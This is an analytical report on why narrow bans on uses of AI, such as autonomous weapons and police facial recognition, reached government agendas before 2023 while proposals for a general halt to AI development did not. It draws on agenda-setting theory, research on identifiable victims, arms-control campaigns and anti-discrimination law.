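# Why bans on particular uses of AI were politically thinkable before 2023 when a general halt to AI was not

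## The proposals before 2023 and what it means for one to be politically thinkable

Between 2012 and 2022, governments, city councils and United Nations bodies debated whether to forbid particular uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the debate concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and facial recognition software, which police use to match a face on camera against stored photographs. By the end of 2022, states had discussed autonomous weapons for eight years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 UN treaty to which states add protocols restricting particular weapons, and more than a dozen American cities had barred their police from using facial recognition. Over the same decade, no legislature, treaty body or regulator seems to have received a proposal to stop the development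 of AI as a whole. Nobody can fully prove this, but the closest apparent exception, a congressional hearing in 2003, was about a different subject.

A ban on police facial recognition is a narrow restraint: a ban, a moratorium or a voluntary refusal that covers one use or type of AI system and leaves the rest of AI development alone. (A moratorium is a ban meant to last for a set time or until stated conditions are met.) A general halt would stop or pause the development of AI as a whole, or of the most capable AI systems whatever their use. The main narrow proposals before 2023 were these:

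- November 2012: Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic call for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, that is, a ban adopted before the weapons come into use.
- May 2013: Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asks states to declare national moratoria on such weapons.
- May 2014: the CCW's member states hold their first meeting on the subject in Geneva.
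- June 2018: Google says that it will not design AI for use in weapons.
- May 2019: San Francisco bars its police and other city departments from using facial recognition.
- October 2019: California enacts a three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras.
- June 2020: Amazon stops selling facial recognition to the police for a year.
- April 2021: the European Commission proposes the AI Act, which would forbid a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities.
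- September 2021: Michelle Bachelet, the UN human rights chief, calls for a moratorium on AI systems that put human rights at serious risk.

Bachelet's appeal was the broadest of these, but it covered only AI systems that might harm people's rights.

### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

The choice between stopping a whole field and stopping part of it predates all of these campaigns. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for Wired (2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of atoms) and robotics, where he thought computing power might allow a machine as intelligent as a person by about 2030. He worried most that the products of all these fields might copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control.

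Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He rejected the alternatives. Leaving the Earth, he argued, would abandon most of the people on it, and defensive shields would come too late or be as dangerous as the thing they guarded against. A nanotechnological "immune system" for the planet, for instance, might attack the biosphere. His model was the way countries had given up biological weapons. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing them, reasoning that they were hard to create but, once created, easy for others to copy. The conventions of 1972 on biological weapons and 1993 on chemical weapons followed.

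He also saw where the model fitted badly. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century largely in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale. Joy wrote that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder a ban is to verify. He expected verification to need something like the inspection regime for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and to meet strong resistance from people defending their privacy and trade secrets. He wrote of "certain" technologies within the fields but did not say which research should stop. His proposal therefore falls somewhat short of a general halt as defined above, but he did not define its limits by particular uses.

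Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose forecasts had helped alarm Joy, replied to him that October. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and said he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought them impossible. He wrote that he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment. People could give up all technology, as Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had demanded; whole fields, such as nanotechnology, which is how Kurzweil read Joy; or only specific dangerous designs within a field. Kurzweil accepted only the last of these, "fine-grained" relinquishment.

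His example came from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, which had proposed a guideline under which researchers would not build physical devices that could replicate in a natural environment. A further rule would forbid replicating devices that carry their own instructions for replication. Each device would have to fetch them from a secure central server, so cutting off the server would stop the copying. An engineer can tell from a design whether it breaks such a rule.

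Kurzweil gave several arguments against giving up whole fields. People with cancer were waiting for treatments that the same research might produce. Competition made technical progress an economic necessity, and relinquishing it would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Many separate efforts at miniaturisation were leading to nanotechnology, so nobody could close it down like a single project. A broad ban would also drive research underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise.

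The last of these arguments is weaker than he wanted, since a terrorist could ignore a fine-grained rule as easily as a broad one. Kurzweil partly conceded this in a letter to Wired, writing that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem by itself but would give people time to develop defences. The arguments about benefits and drawbacks are stronger because they distinguish the two proposals. A rule against free-living replicators would hold medicine back very little, while an end to nanotechnology might hold it back a great deal. But his reply has a gap that matters for what came later, because all his examples of acceptable relinquishment concern nanotechnology, and he named no design feature of an intelligent machine that researchers could agree to leave out.

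Other critics rejected Joy's proposal for different reasons. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil and Dertouzos both rejected relinquishment but agreed on little else. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that people had proved incapable of judging where technologies were headed and that nobody had any basis for saying whether machine intelligence would arrive, so he saw no sense in renouncing a technology because of such forecasts. Another reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called Joy's plan a "utopian fantasy" that enforcement would turn into a dystopia, but it too spoke favorably of Kurzweil's fine-grained version.

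The narrow restraints of the following decades resemble what Kurzweil accepted, except that he accepted limits on a particular design, while most of the AI proposals would limit a particular use. San Francisco's rule, for example, governs what police officers may do with facial recognition but does not stop a company in the city from improving the software.

### The hearing of 2003

Joy's fears reached a legislature in April 2003, when the science committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. The background paper for members, printed in the committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), summarised his essay and added that many experts had dismissed his predictions as science fiction. Kurzweil testified that relinquishing nanotechnology would mean relinquishing practically all technology, which he thought would take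 a totalitarian state. One member, Nick Smith of Michigan, complained about groups that wanted a complete moratorium on nanotechnology research and commercialisation.

People in the committee room did argue about halting a whole field of technology, but the field was nanotechnology, not AI, and the bill before the committee would fund it. The resulting law, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. One clause raises a concern also found in Joy's essay. It requires officials to ensure that ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", are "considered during the development of nanotechnology". Congress had therefore heard of machines cleverer than people by 2003, and it asked for research into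 the ethics while the work went ahead.

Nothing closer than this turns up before 2023, but that year the situation changed within weeks. In March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In April, members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the AI Act responded to the letter, saying that their bill was meant for "specific high-risk use-cases" and that powerful general-purpose systems needed additional rules. By May, a resolution before the California Legislature (2023) urged the federal government to impose a moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

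### Defining "politically thinkable"

In this report, a proposal is politically thinkable when it is on the formal agenda of a body with power to decide, whether or not that body later adopts it. This definition is narrower than the more familiar Overton window. Joseph Overton, who worked at a think tank in Michigan in the 1990s, used the image of a window for the range of policies that a politician can support without appearing extreme to voters. The concept is useful, but that range is harder to measure than what is on an agenda, because official bodies publish their agendas.

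The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the standard account of how an issue gets onto a government's agenda. It describes three mostly independent streams: problems that officials have noticed, policies that specialists have worked out in advance, and politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. An issue rises when the streams meet, often after a crisis or a change of government, and usually because someone persistent has been waiting with a proposal ready. On this account, even a grave problem needs a workable proposal attached to it.

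A proposal can be politically thinkable without being popular. In June 2019, a month after San Francisco's ban, the Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of American adults trusted law enforcement to use facial recognition responsibly. But the city's supervisors needed votes only from San Franciscans, who may well have felt otherwise.

A proposal does not have to be feasible to be politically thinkable. In June 1946 the United States formally presented the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. The plan failed, and Joy, writing in Wired, cites the historian Richard Rhodes's view that Stalin's government would almost certainly have refused it whatever its terms.

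A politically thinkable restraint is not necessarily a wise one. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which for about thirty years banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that by her figure was killing 500,000 people a year. That ban may have been a terrible mistake.

Proposals travel different distances, and a yes-or-no test would hide this. The following ladder is a device for the present comparison, with no standing in political science:

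1. Someone voices the proposal in public.
2. An established organisation takes it up.
3. It stands on the agenda of a body that can decide.
4. Members of that body negotiate or vote on it.
5. The body adopts it.

A proposal is politically "thinkable" when it reaches the third step. Joy's had reached the first, and he tried to move it to the second by asking the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take up his concerns alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, the scientists' meetings on arms control.

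It is not always clear what counts as reaching the third step. Anyone may send the UK Parliament a petition, and people have used its website to ask for a global moratorium on developing AI technology, but appearing on the website does not by itself put a petition on the agenda. Some petitions are rejected before they appear there. Parliament rejected *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence* because it was unclear what the petitioner wanted the government or Parliament to do. California's resolution is harder to place. The state's legislators could decide whether to urge a moratorium but had no power to impose it, so the resolution was on the third step, but the moratorium itself arguably was not.

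Getting from the third step to the fifth can take a very long time. Eight years of talks on autonomous weapons had produced no binding rule by the end of 2022. Whatever put the weapons on the agenda was evidently not enough to get a ban adopted, so an explanation of why a ban is discussed may not explain whether it is adopted.

### The usual explanation and its rival

People usually explain the contrast by features of the proposals themselves. Narrow bans addressed harms to identifiable victims, could draw on existing law, such as the laws of war or the laws against discrimination, and had precedents in earlier bans. They also required giving up little, as when a city forgoes a single police tool. The development of general AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, threatened harm that was diffuse and speculative, and governments had put AI at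 the centre of their economic plans. Two of these points already appear in the replies to Joy, where Kurzweil objects to how much would be given up and Dertouzos objects to the speculation.

One explanation is that a general halt stayed off the agenda because the harms it would prevent were speculative. A survey of the field, *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022), gives this some support. It cites facial recognition software that performs many times worse on darker faces, but relies on predictions about an uncertain future for the loss of human control over AI. However, it also says that the harms AI already does are spread widely and hard to trace to AI rather than other causes. And it treats autonomous weapons largely as a future danger, possibly a new weapon of mass destruction, that may only recently have been used in combat for the first time. Autonomous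 weapons were still on the agenda in 2014, so speculative harm does not by itself keep a proposal off it.

The rival explanation is that the people who might have proposed a general halt rarely did. Grace, a researcher who worries that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wrote in December 2022 that others with the same worry had historically "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing AI down. She called this an impression from her own part of a large community. If she is right about the rest of it, no official body had rejected a general halt before 2023, because hardly anyone had proposed one to them.

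## Identifiable victims and recognisable injuries

The usual explanation begins with victims. An identifiable victim is a particular person who has been harmed and whom others can point to, rather than a statistic or someone who may be harmed in future. The economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction in a 1968 essay on what it is worth spending to save lives. He expected that if a six-year-old girl needed thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, strangers would swamp the post office with coins for her. But if people read a report that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate and slightly more patients would die, he thought hardly anybody would weep or write a cheque.

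The patients' deaths would be as real as the girl's, but nobody can say in advance who will die. If city councillors and diplomats react as Schelling expected donors to, they should be more willing to consider a ban that would have spared a known person than one that lowers the probability of harm.

### How strong the effect is in experiments

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known test of Schelling's idea. The researchers approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania and paid each of them five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology products. The money came with a letter inviting them to give any of it to Save the Children for the food crisis in southern Africa and Ethiopia. Some letters gave statistics about starvation, while others had a photograph and a short description of one little girl.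 People who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the statistics.

Those figures come from the half of the participants who got only the letter. The other half first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They then gave the girl $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26, so the lesson made people less generous to her without making them noticeably more generous to the others. An official deciding on a ban usually has a briefing paper full of numbers, and may react more like the people who had the lesson.

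A photograph and a story tell a donor more than that a particular victim exists. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already tried to isolate the effect of identification. In one of their experiments, participants who had kept their money could share it with others who had lost theirs and were identified only by number. They gave more if the recipient's number had already been drawn than if it was still to be drawn. In another, people were asked to help house a needy family that either "has been selected" or "will be selected". Nobody learned which family it was, but people gave more when the family had already been chosen. This is close to the difference between a harm that has already happened to someone and one that is still to come.

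Later and larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. When researchers pooled 41 studies in 2016, they found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in help. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as an appeal for money with a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame for being poor. One of the studies, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the pooled results and found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they estimated the correlation at 0.002. They also ran a registered replication of the Pennsylvania experiment and found no effect. An online atlas of replications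 lists theirs as the only attempt so far to replicate *Sympathy and callousness*, and records it as failed.

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports a null result from five studies with 7,996 participants. In most of them, participants imagined an email from a kindergarten asking for money to buy Christmas presents for poor children. Some saw a picture of a girl, and some also read that she was Laura, aged four, whose parents could barely pay for rent and food. The picture and the story changed how participants felt but did not raise the amount they said they would give. In a study about childhood cancer, participants who read a personal letter from a child's parents had stronger feelings but offered less money than those who read a plain description of the hospital's work.

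These donations were imaginary, whereas the students' dollars were real, so there may still be a small effect on real giving. But a ban is a policy, not a donation, and researchers who test support for policies have tended to find the opposite, that appeals built on one person do worse. The laboratory effect now looks too weak to explain why a legislature would take up one kind of ban and ignore another.

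### What victims do for a campaign

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of campaigns that cross national borders, the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that campaigners do best with issues that involve bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially if a short and clear causal chain links the harm to someone responsible. They thought that denials of legal equality also made good issues. When a prisoner is tortured, for example, it is clear who was hurt and who is to blame. Activists held the World Bank responsible for the damage done by projects it paid for, but had more trouble blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger and food riots, because so many other decisions came between the Fund's actions and the harm.

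Keck and Sikkink's claim can be true even if the laboratory effect is zero. The experimenters described the same harm in two ways and compared how much strangers gave, whereas Keck and Sikkink compared different harms and asked which ones campaigners could organise around. Besides attracting sympathy, victims can testify to a committee or sue, and doctors can count their wounds. A surgeon's tally of amputations is a statistic in Schelling's terms because it identifies nobody, but it still shows the injury and its cause. The weakness of Keck and Sikkink's evidence is that it comes from a few case studies, which cannot separate out other advantages that successful campaigns may have had.

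The campaign against anti-personnel landmines, which led to a treaty banning them in 1997, fits this description well. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000) traces how its organisers made a humanitarian issue out of a weapon that governments had treated as a military matter and that every state still regarded as legal in 1994. Much of the material came from people who treated the wounded. A 1991 study counted more than 30,000 amputees among Cambodia's 8.5 million inhabitants, and another 5,000 in refugee camps on the Thai border. Doctors in Red Cross hospitals calculated that 100 people injured by mines needed about 103 units of blood, compared with 45 for 100 wounded people overall. Photographs showed individual people who had lost legs, and the campaign brought survivors to international conferences. Rutherford thinks this use of victims was perhaps the main reason the ban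 attracted so much attention so quickly.

Some of the campaign's other numbers were badly inflated. An early estimate put 35 million mines in Afghanistan. Even the later figure of 10 million would have required Soviet forces to lay 3,000 a day for nine years. A Red Cross deminer said the estimate for Angola implied four jumbo jets full of mines landing every day for twenty years. Few people questioned such figures until the months before the treaty was signed, when the issue was already well established. People could see the amputees' injuries without relying on these estimates.

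Mines maimed large numbers of people in Afghanistan and Cambodia throughout the 1980s, but no government proposed a ban at the time. Rutherford uses this to argue that campaigning organisations did more than the injuries to put mines on the agenda. That seems right, though the organisations could hardly have run their campaign without the injuries.

Computer scientists produced the first important evidence about facial recognition. In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin tone and gender. The worst program misjudged 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women, while none misjudged more than 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from matching a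 face to a police photograph, as Amazon pointed out when a follow-up study criticised its software. But in July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's matching software on photographs of every member of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Nobody had been hurt, but the people with power to regulate the technology could see that it had misidentified their own colleagues.

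The US standards institute NIST published much broader tests of face matching in December 2019, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The gap varied widely between algorithms, and some of the more accurate ones had little or none.

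Facial recognition then had an identifiable victim in Robert Williams, a Black man whom police arrested in January 2020 outside his home near Detroit, in front of his wife and two young daughters. Software had matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image of a man stealing watches from a shop. The police held him for about thirty hours before it became clear that they had the wrong person. His case fits Keck and Sikkink's account except that he suffered no physical wound. An innocent man lost his liberty, and the causal chain from the software to the detectives to the arrest was short.

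The dates fit poorly with the usual explanation that identifiable victims prompted the bans. Williams's story became public only in late June 2020, when it was reported as the first known case of its kind. Amazon had suspended sales of facial recognition to the police two weeks earlier, and San Francisco had banned its police from using the technology thirteen months earlier, before the NIST results came out. San Francisco's supervisors acted on evidence about groups and on a prediction, writing in their ordinance that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of constant government monitoring. Detroit, whose police had arrested Williams, did not pass a ban after his story came out. Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

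Error rates are also an argument for better software, at least as much as for a ban. A company can answer "Gender Shades" by training its program on more varied faces. San Francisco's second reason, constant monitoring, would apply even more strongly to a program that never made a mistake, but the harm is to everyone who walks down a street. Evidence about who was misidentified helped to get facial recognition discussed, but supporters of a complete ban also needed the argument about this more diffuse harm.

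### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Blinding laser weapons fit the pattern of identifiable victims even less well. When states agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, almost nobody had yet been blinded by one. The weapons had first come up at a diplomatic conference in the 1970s, where they were classed as future weapons and seemed less urgent than napalm, which was already burning people. By the time of the second attempt, armies had used some lasers in the field, but advocates of a ban still could not point to large numbers of injured people.

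Campaigners against blinding laser weapons could point to an injury that everyone already understood. Most people can imagine going blind and dread it, and societies had long experience of blinded veterans, including men blinded by gas in the First World War. Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross convened four meetings of experts to discuss the technology, its medical and psychological effects, and the law. Advocates of a ban emphasised that the damage would be sudden and irreversible and that no artificial eye could restore sight. They had to overcome the objection that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him. They also wanted to protect soldiers, who are not the innocent and vulnerable victims of Keck and Sikkink's account, but the causal chain was very short, since one person points a beam at another's eyes.

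Autonomous weapons are harder to explain. They had no known victims when the campaign against them began in 2013, and they would not leave a characteristic injury. A machine that chooses its own target inflicts the same wound as one fired by remote control, and an observer may be unable to tell from outside which kind fired. Engineers can add autonomy to many different weapons, so no single object could serve as the campaign's equivalent of the mine. Even so, states were discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW in Geneva within about a year.

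Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*, call the campaign a puzzle for theories, including Keck and Sikkink's, that explain the choice of causes by features of the issue. They point out that it lacked an identifiable group of victims and a government willing to lead, and that some respected figures in humanitarian work thought robotic weapons might reduce civilian deaths. They explain the campaign instead by the careers and contacts of professional campaigners, who had worked together on earlier weapons and moved on to the next one. If they are right, experienced campaigners can get a weapon onto an agenda without identifiable victims, and victims matter less than the usual explanation assumes.

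I would not conclude from this that the kind of harm was irrelevant, however.

Campaigners called autonomous weapons "killer robots", a phrase that lets anyone picture the injury, which is death. The campaign had no real victims to show, so it used invented ones. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill students. Relying on fiction also weakened the campaign, because newspapers illustrated their reports with pictures of the Terminator and governments that opposed a ban could dismiss the talks as speculation about weapons that did not exist. Countries signed a treaty banning landmines about five years after six organisations jointly called for a ban, whereas eight years of talks on autonomous weapons produced no binding rule. The two cases differed in many other ways, including how useful armies expected the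 weapons to be, but real victims may well matter more for getting a ban adopted than for getting it discussed.

A narrow restraint could reach an agenda without an identifiable victim, as happened in San Francisco, the laser talks and the autonomous weapons talks. In each case, though, people could picture a particular harm to a particular sort of person, and could trace it to a device and whoever used it. Tracing the harm is the harder condition to meet, because a film can make almost any danger easy to picture, and films about murderous computers are older than any of these campaigns.

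### When the victims would be everyone

The victims of general AI would be everyone alive, or people not yet born. The psychology of helping gives no clear prediction about a harm of this size. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, examines compassion fade, the tendency to offer less help as the number of people in need grows. By that logic, eight billion victims should move people very little. But people also respond to proportions. As Small and colleagues explain, ten deaths in a village of 200 cause more concern than ten deaths in a country of millions, and a single identified child counts as one out of one. If only proportions mattered, the death of everyone should alarm people as much as the death of that child. Neither result comes from experiments on anything like human extinction, so both are weak evidence here.

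Keck and Sikkink's account is more useful because it focuses on the causal chain. Before 2023, someone who wanted a general halt had to argue that current research would lead to much more capable systems, that people would fail to control one of them, and that it would then kill or disempower them by means nobody could specify. Several companies and thousands of researchers would have contributed, most of them through work that was harmless in itself. The harm could not have been traced to an existing device or to a user who had aimed it. People not yet born are in an even worse position because they cannot testify, sue or be examined by a doctor.

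The obvious objection is nuclear war, which also threatened everyone, including future generations, and produced some of the largest protests in history. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a nuclear freeze, meaning that both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In May 1983 the US House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of a freeze. So the threat of a harm to everyone, which might never happen, put a broad halt on the agenda of a national legislature.

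The objection defeats the simple claim that a threat to everyone has no constituency. It does less damage to the restated feature, because nuclear weapons had victims with recognisable injuries. Photographs showed the burns of people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and survivors travelled abroad to describe what had happened to them. In March 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died that September. A petition against nuclear weapons that began among residents of Tokyo collected more than 30 million signatures in Japan. The causal chain was also short, since everyone knew which governments owned the bombs.

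The million people who marched against nuclear weapons in 1982 were mainly afraid of a future war, and most had never met a survivor of an atomic bombing. That fear explains much of the turnout, but the protesters could also point to what one bomb had already done to a city. Nobody can say whether as many would have marched without that example. People worried about general AI before 2023 had no comparable event to point to. They also had no comparable movement, and we can't tell from the nuclear case which absence mattered more.

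## Existing law: humanitarian law and anti-discrimination law

Campaigners who have shown that a weapon or a program hurts people must still persuade officials to forbid it. This is easier if officials already accept a rule against something similar. In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, a study of the landmine campaign, the political scientist Richard Price (1998) used the term "grafting" for winning support for a new rule by attaching it to one that people already accept.

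Governments already accepted that soldiers must not attack civilians. Campaigners pointed out that a mine explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or civilian, perhaps years after the war. A government that wanted to keep its mines could dispute the facts or promise to fence its minefields, but it could hardly defend killing civilians. The campaigners therefore only had to win an argument about mines, which is easier than winning one about the ethics of war. Once states had banned mines, opponents of cluster bombs could use that ban as a precedent. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, describe how these opponents compared unexploded bomblets with mines, since both go on killing civilians after a war ends.

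### The rules of war and the forum for them

Opponents of autonomous weapons could base their case on several existing rules of international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. Most of these rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

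| Rule | What it requires | Argument against autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Armies may attack only combatants and military objects, and may not use weapons that they cannot aim at a specific military target. | Software cannot reliably tell a civilian from a combatant. |
| Proportionality | Armies may not attack if they expect harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military advantage. | Weighing lives against military advantage takes human judgement. |
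| Unnecessary suffering | Armies may not use weapons that injure combatants in ways that serve no military purpose. | Hardly any, because the rule concerns the wound and not who chose the target. |
| Martens clause | Where no treaty covers a case, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people. | The public finds it abhorrent that a machine should decide to kill. |
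| Article 36 | A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use. | Reviewers cannot predict how such a weapon will behave in situations that nobody tested. |

The case for banning autonomous weapons rested mainly on distinction, the rule in humanitarian law that attackers must tell civilians from fighters. Rosert and Sauer found that all the major supporters of a ban put the danger to civilians first, as the campaigns against mines and cluster bombs had done. They think the argument is sound for current and foreseeable machines. Whether someone counts as a civilian depends on what he is doing and why. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his goats, and telling which takes an understanding of the local society that programmers do not know how to put into software.

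The other rules were less useful. The Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899, lets campaigners cite opinion polls as evidence about the public conscience. In a 2018 poll, 71 percent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. But lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself. Article 36 helps both sides. It requires states to review their new weapons, so a government can say that the law already deals with the problem. Britain argued roughly this in 2015, saying that humanitarian law was sufficient and a ban unnecessary.

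States also had a place to discuss these arguments. The CCW's full title refers to weapons that "May Be Deemed to Be Excessively Injurious or to Have Indiscriminate Effects", which the rules on unnecessary suffering and distinction also cover. A diplomat who thought autonomous weapons were indiscriminate therefore did not have to explain why the CCW should consider them. Each of the convention's protocols can also cover a single weapon, such as blinding lasers, which gave states a ready form of treaty. Heyns took his proposal to the UN Human Rights Council, and within six months the CCW's members had agreed to talks.

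States could agree to talks under the CCW without committing themselves to a ban. The CCW works by consensus, so a single objecting state can prevent the adoption of a protocol. The talks began informally and moved in 2016 to a group of governmental experts. Rosert and Sauer report that some major states resisted any regulation more or less openly, and that in 2019 the group's allotted time fell from two weeks to seven days. The choice of forum therefore helps explain why the subject reached the agenda so quickly and why the talks then achieved so little.

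### Lawful uses and human dignity

Existing law also supplied an argument against a ban. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, who both worked at the US Naval War College, accused Human Rights Watch of confusing rules against weapons that are unlawful in themselves with rules against unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful in themselves, so an army may not use them even against enemy soldiers. A rifle is lawful, although shooting a prisoner with it is not. On their account, a weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if nobody could ever use it without putting civilians at excessive risk.

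Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of the Scud missile. Iraq acted unlawfully when it fired Scuds towards cities in the Gulf War of 1990–91, because they were too inaccurate to hit the military targets there reliably. But it could lawfully have fired the same missiles at troops in open desert. By this reasoning, even an autonomous weapon that could not recognise civilians at all might be lawful to use against a tank formation in a remote desert, or from a warship on the high seas, far from shipping routes. Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that some autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves and that the law would severely limit the use of others. They thought these restrictions were enough, and that a complete ban, adopted before anyone knew what the weapons would look like, might rule out machines that would harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

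Schmitt and Thurnher seem to be right that the rule of distinction does not already forbid every autonomous weapon, but that does not make a ban unnecessary. Most states banned landmines even though armies could lawfully lay them where there were no civilians, because armies had not kept them to such places. A ban can remove a choice that a rule about use leaves to commanders under pressure. Grafting a ban onto the rule of distinction only requires that both serve the same purpose. Schmitt and Thurnher's point about civilians is harder to answer, because if a machine spared more civilians than soldiers do, the purpose of distinction would count in favour of the machine.

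Rosert and Sauer support a ban but share part of this worry. They thought it unlikely, but possible, that machines would learn to distinguish civilians from combatants well, in which case the argument from distinction would no longer hold. Even while it holds, the argument leaves room for a compromise in which states allow the weapons at sea or in closed-off areas. It also implies that killing combatants with such machines is acceptable, which they deny.

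They would therefore put the argument from human dignity first and the argument from distinction second. Their dignity argument is that a machine that selects and kills a person treats her as a data point and has no conception of what it means to take a life, so a human should always make that decision. Better sensors would not remove this objection, which applies to soldiers as much as civilians.

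Critics reply that dignity has no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer answer that "civilian" and "proportionality" are vague too, and armies manage to work with them. Critics also object that the victim is equally dead whether a human or a machine does the killing. Rosert and Sauer answer that a society whose soldiers no longer bear the burden of killing may lose touch with its humanitarian norms. This fear is plausible, but it concerns the society that kills, and gives the victim no clear reason to prefer a human killer. A landmine or an artillery shell does not recognise its victim as a person either. Defenders of the dignity argument have to explain why choosing a target by software is worse than not choosing a particular person at all.

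The argument from dignity also loses much of the advantage of grafting. Dignity appears in the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no rule of war requires that only humans choose whom to kill, so campaigners have to argue for the principle itself. In August 2018 the CCW's expert group proposed ten guiding principles. By Rosert and Sauer's count, five were legal and none mentioned human dignity. They concede that dignity has less standing in that forum and suggest that the argument might do better elsewhere, such as in the UN General Assembly.

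### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Opponents of police facial recognition and biased hiring software could build on anti-discrimination law. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, recognises two theories of discrimination, as the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer rejects an applicant because she is Black. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if the employer did not intend it. The Supreme Court first accepted this second theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company had required a certain level of education or a passing test score for its best-paid departments.

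The disparate impact doctrine works well for software. A program has no motives for a court to examine, and its developers may have deliberately left race out of its data, but an investigator can still count how many people of each race it selects.

The usual way of counting is the four-fifths rule, which American agencies adopted in 1978. In the guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, as EEOC (2024) prints them, regulators generally take it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose that an algorithm decides which applicants a company will interview:

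- It selects 240 of 800 white applicants, a rate of 30 percent.
- It selects 42 of 200 Black applicants, a rate of 21 percent.
- The ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70, which is below 0.80.

The algorithm would have had to select 48 Black applicants, or 24 percent, to reach the threshold. But this is only a rule of thumb. If 20 Black applicants had applied and the algorithm had selected four, the ratio would be 0.67, but selecting one more would have raised it to 0.83. The guidelines allow regulators to disregard a gap based on such small numbers, and to act on a gap smaller than the rule requires if it is both statistically and practically significant.

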